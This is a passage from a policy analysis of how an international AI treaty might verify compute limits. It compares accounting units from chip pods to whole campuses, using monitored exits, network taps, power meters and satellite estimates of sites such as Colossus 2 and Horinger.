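16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The paper's own estimate is two years because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Either way, the cheat would have to run an illegal computation for a long time.

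One critic considers the limit too low. The critic took the largest training runs to be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to complete one. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years, so the critic suggested 64 as the limit. The reply was that most of the disagreement comes from whether the run to prevent is 10²⁴ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This seems right. With 64 H100s, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the treaty's cap on training should find a limit of 64 too high.

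The authors think the limit may even have to come down to 8 chips, but they hesitate to go that low because of enforcement. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

Hardware progress is already reducing the number of chips that fit under the limit. Four of NVIDIA's newest chips exceed it, with a combined 16,000 trillion FLOP per second against 15,824 trillion. Algorithmic progress could be worse for the treaty. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two to give the same protection. This is one reason the proposal would also restrict research.

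### Fixed sets

Manufacturers could also build the pod's boundary into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "fixed sets", an idea from earlier work by Kulp and others. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others in that pod. If the chips detect an unauthorized change, such as an extra chip or altered firmware, they stop working.

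*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests pods of perhaps 128 chips, with links between pods so slow that a large training run would take around 100 times as long. The pods could still serve customers, because inference (running a finished model for its users) would hardly slow down when the questions and answers take up so little bandwidth.

Suppose a pod produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each. It has to send out 4 megabytes per second, which is easy over a 25-gigabit link. Now suppose the pod is helping to train a model with a trillion parameters, and after each step it sends out an update of two bytes per parameter. That comes to 2 terabytes. A Vera Rubin rack with its normal outward links could send this in about 0.14 seconds, but over a 25-gigabit link it would take almost 11 minutes. In a run of 100,000 steps, the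 pod would spend two years just sending updates. (Developers are finding ways to send much less, which matters for any boundary that workloads can cross.)

The verifier could count sealed pods instead of chips. The seal would not limit what a pod computes, though, and today's tightly connected groups are powerful enough for this to matter. At half of peak 8-bit throughput, 128 H100s would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, one Vera Rubin rack in 18 days, and one Atlas 950 in about three days. None of them would have to send any updates across the pod's boundary.

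Repairs are another problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a training run with 466 interruptions in 54 days, in which confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. If a set's membership is fixed, each failed chip permanently shrinks the pod. If chips can be swapped, the verifier needs to be sure that each new chip really is a replacement, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

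They also describe a more flexible version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and will communicate with only a limited number of other chips, and a regulator can raise or lower that number. This makes repairs easier, but an attacker could forge an instruction to raise the cap. In both versions, a cheat could also compromise a few devices and use them as bridges to pass combined updates between pods, without having to break into every chip.

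Companies are building some of the necessary hardware for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but that the links between chips would probably need separate encryption hardware. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin rack has a single protected environment that covers all 72 chips and the links between them, and can supply cryptographic proof of its state. That makes the rack a convenient unit for a cloud customer who trusts NVIDIA, but a rival government may not trust the company.

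### Monitored pods

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* starts from that distrust and avoids relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. It is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty. In the proposed system, the operator groups ordinary AI servers inside a perimeter and puts a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, on every link that crosses it. The verifier receives hashed records, which protect the operator's secrets, and can later have a random sample of the work rerun to check whether the results match.

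This is close to how a material balance area works, with the taps as the measurement points. In principle, the declared work should explain nearly all the traffic leaving the pod. A secret training run inside the pod would still have to bring in data and send out the finished model, and someone would have to account for that traffic.

For inference, Cankaya thinks a perimeter could enclose as few as several hundred accelerators. The chips that share a model would all be inside, so their heaviest traffic would never reach a tap. The traffic crossing the boundary would mostly be requests, answers, files and server-management instructions, which are much easier to record and more informative than the raw numbers that chips exchange.

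Cankaya states that training requires a larger perimeter than serving customers does, potentially as large as the whole cluster in a training run, or else taps on the internal networks that carry updates and saved copies of the model. Those networks are so fast that the verifier would probably have to sample their traffic at random, and engineers have not yet established whether optical splitters will work reliably at such speeds. An operator who serves customers by day and trains at night would need small units for serving and a large one for training. Cankaya leaves the size of the unit to negotiation between the two sides.

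The draft also contains an optional check that is especially suited to the scale-up domain. The verifier fills all of a pod's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it under a tight deadline. If the correct data comes back in time, the memory had no room for a hidden model. The check requires tens of minutes of downtime for the chips' working memory and hours for the drives. Tightly connected machines can fetch data from each other so quickly that the verifier may be unable to tell which one answered, so it makes sense to test them as a group. Cankaya expects one probe per domain to cost far less than the hardware it monitors, but no one has yet shown that such a probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

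The cost of the taps is also uncertain. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The estimate for taps on the frontend network assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests and answers, but nobody has published a good breakdown of the traffic into and out of an AI data center. Baker and colleagues include network taps among six layers of verification. They think operators could add some versions to existing chips, but that the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

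### Who sets the size of the unit

Vendors choose how many chips a domain contains for engineering and commercial reasons. The Atlas 950 has about 20 times as many chips as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, and the planned Atlas 960 will have 15,488, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Within a single generation, Google has both the 9,600-chip pod for training and a 1,152-chip domain for inference, which is described in StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

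NVIDIA's maximum domain size has been steadier, staying at 72 chips from the Blackwell generation to Rubin, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture*. The chip count is misleading, though, because each rack's capacity rose from about 180 to about 290 H100-equivalents. A verifier could record each domain's capacity along with its chips. It is less clear how to handle a vendor that builds bigger domains because its customers want to file fewer accounts.

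In some systems, the operator can also redraw the domain after installation. Lynskey, in *Google TPUs Series*, describes the older TPU v4, which has 4,096 chips in 64 blocks. Optical switches connect the blocks by tilting tiny mirrors, and they can change the connections in less than a millisecond. The same hardware could be one domain in the morning and several smaller ones in the afternoon, without recabling. The simplest rule is to count all the chips that the switches could join as one domain, regardless of how the operator has set the switches on a given day. This unit is stable but larger than many of the jobs that run in it.

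### Too many accounts, or too few

A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,390 accounts if it used NVIDIA's racks, 13 if it used Atlas 950s, and 11 if it used TPU 8t pods. Even the planned site in Japan, for which NVIDIA lists 27,500 Rubin chips, would have around 380 racks. Software can track that many accounts, but people would have to install and guard equipment at every boundary and investigate any discrepancies.

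If each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in any week, the site with NVIDIA racks would have one or two a week, and the site with Huawei pods about one every year and a half. Cankaya warns that a verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether cheating or a technical fault caused it, and that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Small units do let the verifier trace an alarm to one rack. A verifier could keep this advantage by recording data for each rack and drawing up the formal balance for a larger group, which the IAEA's rule on combining areas would allow.

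Larger domains create the opposite difficulty. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months. On NVIDIA hardware, such a project has to spread over dozens of racks, and a verifier could notice the heavy traffic at their edges. An Atlas 950 has enough chips to contain the whole project, so its outward links might carry little more than incoming training data and an outgoing finished model. A verifier who looked only for heavy traffic at the edge would then see nothing unusual. A pod of that size also takes up a room, so guards at the door and taps on the outgoing cables would cover nearly the same boundary.

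## Data halls and buildings

If the accounting unit is a walled space, either a whole building or one data hall inside it, the verifier counts the chips inside and monitors the exits. Hardware can only enter or leave through a door or a loading bay, so someone can record every movement. The walls stay in place for decades, while a vendor can change the size of a pod with every new generation. A data center is also the closest thing in AI to a nuclear plant, because it is an industrial building with guards, few entrances and an operator who already keeps an inventory.

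*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes most of what the verifier would need, although it puts chips ahead of data centers and doesn't present the building as an accounting unit. Countries would report their data centers, register the chips in them and let inspectors check a random sample. If inspections are too rare to catch chips being moved between visits, the verifier would add cameras and perimeter controls. The paper also raises the option of registering data centers that have no AI chips but could take them later, perhaps those that use more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. A building-level account for such a site would start at zero chips.

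### Drawing up a building balance

Consider a building with three halls of 200 NVIDIA racks each. At 72 chips to a rack it has 43,200 chips, and they draw about 78 megawatts. If the verifier combined the scheme above with ordinary nuclear practice, a quarterly balance could go like this:

1. The operator hands over a floor plan and rack layout that show every door, loading bay, roof hatch, storeroom and cable entry. Inspectors walk through the building to check it. The plan doesn't have to show which model runs on which rack.
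2. The operator lists the serial numbers in each rack, and inspectors check a random sample. The opening count is 43,200 chips in racks plus 360 spares in a storeroom, or 43,560.
3. From then on, all hardware goes through one loading bay, which the operator and the verifier monitor jointly. Staff come and go through separate doors with scanners.
4. Inspectors put seals on the emergency exits, the roof hatches and the storeroom for spares. They install their own cameras, aimed at the racks and the doors.
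5. The operator announces each delivery and shipment in advance, with serial numbers, and monitors at the bay compare the list with the crates. Over the quarter 1,320 chips arrive and 1,296 leave for repair.
6. At the end of the quarter the staff read every serial number again, and inspectors recheck a sample. The books predict 43,560 + 1,320 − 1,296 = 43,584 chips. The staff find 43,580.

Four chips make one tray, so the investigators are probably looking for a single missing tray. It may be on a repair bench that nobody counted, or it may have left in a crate with the wrong paperwork. They have three months of recordings and shipping notices to search. Without monitored exits, they would have only the operator's word and files.

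The 1,296 chips that leave correspond to a failure rate of 3 percent a year, assuming the whole tray is removed whenever one chip fails. At that rate, technicians open three or four racks a day across the building, and each rack about once every six months. Seals on individual racks therefore look workable if someone records each opening and reseals the rack. A seal on a hall door would break at every shift change, so a camera makes more sense there.

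The cameras in this scheme only need to show whether anyone removes chips, brings in unauthorized ones or tampers with the hardware, so they need a view of the racks but not of anyone's screen. Security cameras are already standard in data centers, but the scheme would also give foreign inspectors access to the footage or, more likely, let them install their own equipment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of counting chips as "High" and estimates that it would take less than a year to design and implement. It also rates jointly monitored exits as "High", with an estimate of less than two years. "High" means that the authors know of no major technological hurdle. The authors assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The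 ratings are some evidence that neither measure depends on a new invention, but they are not a forecast of when inspections could begin.

### Monitored exits at missile factories

The arms control precedent for monitored exits is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. It let each side station monitors at the exits of certain missile factories. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, required the host's escort to declare any departing item big enough to contain a mobile intercontinental missile at least 30 minutes before it reached the exit. For a declared missile, monitors could read the unique identifier, look inside the vehicle and take measurements. If the escort declared that a vehicle contained no missile, the host chose whether monitors would measure it,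 weigh it or look inside. Vehicles too small to hold a missile left without further inspection.

A second annex, the State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, lists the equipment the monitors could install and even gives the height of the camera masts. It includes infrared beams, weight sensors, seals for gates, sensor cables along the fence and devices to authenticate data, and much of this equipment would suit a data center.

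Monitors looking for missiles can ignore vehicles too small to hold one, but an AI chip fits in a backpack, so monitors at a data center would have to screen people and parcels, much as airport staff do. They would have a good chance of stopping a large theft, since 1,000 chips fill about 14 racks. Somebody who carried out a few chips at a time might get past them, and the verifier would then have to rely on the closing count to detect the loss.

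Inspectors at START's portals also checked only what left the factory, because the parties wanted to know how many missiles it had produced. At a data center, the verifier has to check arrivals too. Otherwise the operator could bring in undeclared AI chips in crates labeled as ordinary servers, and the count of declared chips would still be correct.

Monitors had done this before START, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how American inspectors at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile plant, used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to check that missiles in departing railcars were not of a banned type. The two governments agreed on the equipment and procedures in a memorandum in December 1989, but they still had a crisis three months later. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*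 recounts how a missile left the plant while the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready for use. An agreement on data centers would need a rule for when a scanner breaks down, because a cloud company that sends chips for repair every day will not want to hold its shipments until the scanner is fixed.

The number of sites is a bigger difference. START provided for continuous monitoring at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Many have no AI chips, but if even a fifth of them had to be monitored, about 100 sites would need permanent monitors. The paper suggests moving AI chips into a small number of data centers, while letting companies and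 individuals keep ownership of them.

New START, the successor treaty of 2010, dropped continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, which worried some observers at the time, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Rivals can sustain monitoring at facility exits for years, but they may also choose not to renew it.

### One hall or the whole building

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "data center" for a building or part of one, so the term doesn't settle how much of a building an account should cover. In the example, the operator could file one balance for the whole building, or separate balances for each of the three halls and the storeroom.

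The loading bay is a reason to choose the building as the accounting unit. All three halls get their hardware through it, and crates wait in a shared area before anyone unpacks them. A verifier who watched only the door of hall 2 could see a tray leave but not whether it went to hall 3 or onto a truck. Accounting by hall also means more paperwork. For each of the 324 repairs in the quarter, a spare tray enters a hall and a failed one leaves it, which adds about seven entries a day. That is tolerable if each hall door has a scanner. Investigators would then know which hall, if any, had lost the missing tray.

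The hall is a useful accounting unit when a building has several tenants. Suppose a bank rents hall 3 for its ordinary servers and an AI company rents the other two halls. The landlord controls the loading bay but may have no right to open the tenants' racks, in which case it can't declare what is in them. The AI company can declare its own halls, and the bank would want to keep foreign inspectors away from its servers.

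But hall 3 is then a good place to hide AI chips. If monitors cover the loading bay for the whole building, they can check the bank's crates for AI chips on the way in, without entering the hall. Some buildings rent out small locked cages in a shared hall, where neither the hall nor the building boundary matches who owns the equipment. The verifier would need an account for each cage, or a rule that AI chips above some number must have a hall to themselves.

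Electricity use is easier to interpret for a single hall than for a whole building. If the AI company's halls draw 26 megawatts each and the bank's draws 2, two hidden AI racks would add about 0.26 megawatts, which is 0.5 percent of the building's load and 13 percent of the bank's. It is also hard to compare the load with the declared chips when old and new chips, or AI and non-AI hardware, share a meter, and an operator can more easily limit a hall to one type of hardware than a building. But halls often share equipment. One cooling plant may serve all three, and backup power lines may let one hall draw on another's supply, so inspectors would need meters on the distribution panels inside each hall as well as at the building's main supply.

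It seems best to guard the building as a whole but account for compute by hall. If one company occupies the whole building, the verifier can combine the halls into a single balance and keep the hall records for investigations.

### The US definition of a computing cluster

The United States once wrote a data center boundary into its own reporting rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the text in the Federal Register (2023) applied this duty to any cluster with:

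- "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- links between them, so that they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (two machines count as connected if a chain of such links joins them);
- "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second" for training AI.

The last condition is inexact because the definition didn't specify a numerical precision. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and half as many at 8-bit precision. Chipmakers also quote speeds with "sparsity", a feature that doubles the theoretical maximum by skipping zeros. At 8-bit precision with sparsity, about 25,000 H100s would be enough, which is still about 1,600 times the threshold of 16 in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

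In September 2024 BIS, the agency that enforces US export controls, proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the reference to a single data center, raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparsity, but still did not specify a numerical precision. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of clusters they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS had to ask about AI models, their weights and their safety; it could also have asked for a count of chips, but didn't have to. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

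The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical sites, with H100s at 16-bit precision and no sparsity.

| Configuration | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Building inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 chips in one building, 400 Gbit/s links | Covered | Covered | 110,000 |
| 60,000 chips in each of two buildings, 400 Gbit/s links throughout | Missed, if each building is a separate data center | Covered | Two accounts of 60,000 |
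| 120,000 chips in one building, on two separate networks | Missed | Missed | 120,000 |
| 120,000 chips in one building, 200 Gbit/s links | Covered | Missed | 120,000 |
| 110,000 chips in storage, with no plan to connect them | Missed | Missed | 110,000 |
| 90,000 chips in one building, 400 Gbit/s links | Missed | Missed | 90,000 |

The 120,000 chips on two networks are probably the most troubling case. They could belong to two unrelated tenants, or to one company that plans to join the networks the day after the reporting date. A cluster had to meet building, network and size criteria to fall under the definition, so changing any one of these could exclude it. The proposal removed the building criterion, which brought in the pair of buildings but left the other gaps. The US government, however, wanted information from a handful of large companies and wasn't trying to catch a rival state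 hiding chips.

BIS had not finalized the rule when the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. A July 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) instead defines a data center project by electricity demand, as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. That definition applies to construction permitting and does not create an inventory of chips.

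### Data that leaves by fiber

Data can leave a building without any hardware moving. A link of 100 gigabits per second can carry out a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, in 160 seconds. Loading-bay cameras and chip counts would not detect the transfer. Work also arrives over the network, from customers who may be on another continent. One can fairly object that the building is the wrong boundary for AI, because the things people worry about most enter and leave electronically.

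The reply is that a building account only has to cover hardware, and other checks can cover the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats joint monitoring of network traffic as separate from locating chips, though it says such monitoring may be desirable because it could keep model weights from leaving improperly. Baker and colleagues also keep network taps separate, and they add analog sensors such as power meters. A verifier would use the sensors to check whether the declared work adds up to the total that the data center's chips should have done. That total will be wrong if the building contains 500 undeclared chips.

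This reply works for chip diversion but not for use diversion. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect inspections to establish a data center's size and whether it follows hardware rules. They think inspectors would probably also need chips that log their activity to detect unauthorized training. A building account also cannot show that the building's chips are working with chips in another building on a single training run.

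A building's walls make its cables easier to monitor, because fiber has to enter the building somewhere and an inspector who has checked the floor plan knows where to put a network tap.

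## Campuses and their grid connections

A verifier needs the operator's permission to count chips inside a building, but not to photograph a campus from orbit. The main advantage of using a whole campus as the accounting unit is therefore that the verifier could roughly check the declared size before any inspector arrived.

Heat makes a large campus hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that goes into AI chips turns into heat, and most large sites remove it with equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* cites this cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can find big data centers. Substations and rows of backup generators are also visible.

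Construction also gives a verifier some warning. Huawei began clearing land for its Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took only about eight months to go from clearing land to the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, though it started with an existing building. That is still enough time for a verifier who buys new images every month. Commercial analysts already track construction. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centers were under construction.

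Existing proposals treat these observations as supporting evidence. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use power monitoring and open-source intelligence to locate chips, alongside whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Neither proposes the campus as an accounting unit, so the case for it comes mostly from what outside analysts have managed to do.

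### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group sizes a data center that it cannot enter. Analysts first find the site through news reports, company announcements, permits or a search of satellite images. They then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these counts into the amount of heat the equipment can remove. From there the calculation is short:

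IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

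Judging by the specifications, real cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it, although the analysts had tuned the model on the same reference data. For IT power estimates in general, the group expects 80 percent to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 500 MW implies a true value between about 360 and 700 MW four times out of five. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

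Air quality permits help narrow the range. US operators normally need one for backup diesel generators, because these pollute, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough backup for the whole site, but some of the largest AI sites have much less, so the analysts check the figure against other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources, with estimates of total power ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

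A treaty verifier would also need a method that the other side can repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its methodology but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images. Without such instructions, two governments could disagree about whether a structure in the same image is a chiller.

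### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 MW in August 2026, and the estimate was unchanged through September and into November. It also put the site's computing capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, measured at 8-bit precision.

Most of the 946 MW estimate comes from the owner's figures. A securities filing by SpaceX described three batches of chips with about 210, 220 and at least 400 MW of "compute power", or 830 MW altogether. Epoch AI took this to mean the power of the AI servers and multiplied it by 1.14, its usual allowance for other IT equipment, to get 946 MW. It then checked the estimate against satellite images, in which the cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply for about 900 MW.

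Epoch AI concluded that SpaceXAI had completed its expansion on time, which seems reasonable given the evidence. A verifier who had to confirm the number of chips would be less confident, because the cooling estimate is 96 MW below the headline figure, enough to power about 42,000 chips at this site.

Horinger is a better test of what outsiders can learn without a helpful filing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded one zone as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips because it had very few cooling towers. The cooling on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

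Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored ghosts, which appear when a fan moves between the times the satellite records different colors. Three buildings seemed to be in operation. The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so they inferred the types from Huawei's sales and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

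Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or from 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2 if the Colossus 2 figure is treated as exact. Horinger is clearly much smaller than Colossus 2, but the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. Declarations of 50,000 and 130,000 H100-equivalents would both be consistent with the images.

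The gap is smaller in power than in computing capacity because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 MW in operation, 18 percent of the 946 MW at Colossus 2. A verifier who knew only the megawatts and assumed the same chips at both sites would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

### From megawatts to chips

With meters on the site, the verifier can start from measured power instead of counting fans:

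chips = (grid draw + on-site generation − cooling and other loads) ÷ all-in power per chip

Suppose a campus runs every chip at full power, taking 700 MW from the grid and generating another 300 MW. SpaceX's filing gives 220 MW for 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the server's power. To account for cooling and other losses, Epoch AI assumes that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless evidence supports another value.

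| Step | Total power 1.2 × IT power | Total power 1.4 × IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Power entering the site | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Left for IT equipment | 833 MW | 714 MW |
| Left for AI servers, after dividing by 1.14 | 731 MW | 627 MW |
| Chips, at 2 kilowatts each | 365,000 | 313,000 |
| Chips covered by an error of 5 percent (50 MW) | 18,300 | 15,700 |

An error of 5 percent could thus hide 16,000 to 18,000 chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so even the lower number is about 39,000 H100-equivalents, while the draft treaty's threshold is 16. At half their peak 8-bit speed, those chips would reach the treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

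More accurate utility meters would not help much, because the ones used to bill large customers already have errors far below 5 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other numbers. The choice between 1.2 and 1.4 changes the estimate by 52,000 chips, so the verifier would want separate meters on the cooling plant. The filing implies about 1.9 kilowatts for each GB200, the previous model, so confusing it with the newer model would by itself cause an error of almost 5 percent.

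Chips also don't run at full power all the time. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it covers draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The 1,000 MW campus would average 600 to 800 MW, and an undeclared 50 MW would fit easily within the unused 200 to 400 MW. The verifier could ask for a test with every declared chip at full power and treat any later reading above that level as suspicious. But an operator could avoid such readings by running the hidden chips only when enough declared ones were idle.

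### Where a campus begins and ends

Epoch AI's estimates are for "data centers", which can be single buildings or multi-building sites. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty would need a stricter definition, because an operator with two sites 9 km apart could otherwise choose whether to count them as one data center or two.

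The power supply also complicates the boundary. A site can have several grid connections, and a verifier who meters only the largest one will underestimate the load. Generators on or near the site can also replace the grid entirely. At Colossus 2, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests this may have been to get faster approval. A boundary drawn around the Tennessee site would exclude these turbines, although the chips depended on them.

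Even the number of turbines was hard to establish. When civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, they believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the extra turbines may have arrived between counts, since they were mobile units, which a company can bring in much faster than it can build a power plant. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes the continuing fights over the turbines' permits and pollution.

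Batteries change when a campus draws power from the grid. A July 2026 satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at SpaceXAI's Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. If each stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, together they could supply 50 MW for more than two days without any increase at the grid meter. They eventually have to recharge, so a verifier who adds up energy over a month would still see the load, but one who relies on spot checks might miss it.

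Fast construction can make a correct declaration out of date within days. Between early April and mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 490 to 946 MW as the company added about 220,000 chips in ten weeks. That is about 3,100 chips a day, so reporting five or six days late has the same effect as the 5 percent error in the example. By late November, the estimate had reached 1,246 MW. A campus account would need a rule for unfinished buildings, probably one that counts chips on delivery and requires the operator to declare each phase's planned power in advance.

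Having several tenants on a campus makes it harder to measure how compute is used than to measure capacity. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, but SpaceXAI owns the chips and could declare them all. But where tenants bring their own hardware, the landlord may know only how much power each one has rented. A single declaration for the campus would then have to combine several owners' lists, and someone would have to take responsibility for the total.

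The state line will matter more as the Memphis complex grows. Baxtel's *xAI* reports that SpaceXAI is adding two data center campuses in Southaven, Mississippi, with 420,000 more chips. Under an international agreement, the United States would be the declaring party for both states, so the state line would mainly affect which local office holds the permits. A site that crosses a national border would be harder to account for, since one country could declare the chips and another their generators. The simplest rule is to assign the account to the country where the chips are and meter every power line that reaches them, including those from abroad.

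### Official records of large loads

Utilities, regulators and stock exchanges create records of large sites for their own reasons. A verifier can compare these records with a declaration, so an operator who wanted to understate a campus would have to mislead several offices. The records don't always agree. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 gigawatt more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found that TVA had given no figure for the connection, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* soon confirmed that the link existed, but that doesn't settle how much power it will carry.

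Some newer US rules could produce better records. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sets connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more. Customers have to tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. In October 2025, the US energy secretary proposed that federal regulators standardize how loads above 20 MW connect to the interstate transmission grid. Under the table's assumptions, 75 MW can power about 25,000 GB300 chips, and 20 MW about 7,000.

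These rules are for planning a power grid and don't require anyone to report chips. A request for 500 MW may come from a developer who never builds anything. A company that generates all its own power may not need to file a connection request, so air permits and images of the turbines would be better evidence. Many countries publish much less than the United States, and a verifier there would have to rely on images until the agreement provided something better.

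### Capacity and use

Like a chip count, a campus account can't detect use diversion. From orbit, a campus that trains a prohibited model looks like one that answers customers' questions. Metering power doesn't fully solve this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but notes that on its own it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

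A first declaration arguably only has to establish capacity. Until the parties agree on which sites exist and how big they are, the verifier has no total to compare the declared work against. Nuclear safeguards start similarly, with a state's initial report of all the material it holds. Power evidence suits this stage because it can expose large omissions, such as a campus missing from the list or one that declared 300 MW but has cooling for 900 MW. Using power evidence to work out what the chips have been doing is a separate and harder problem.

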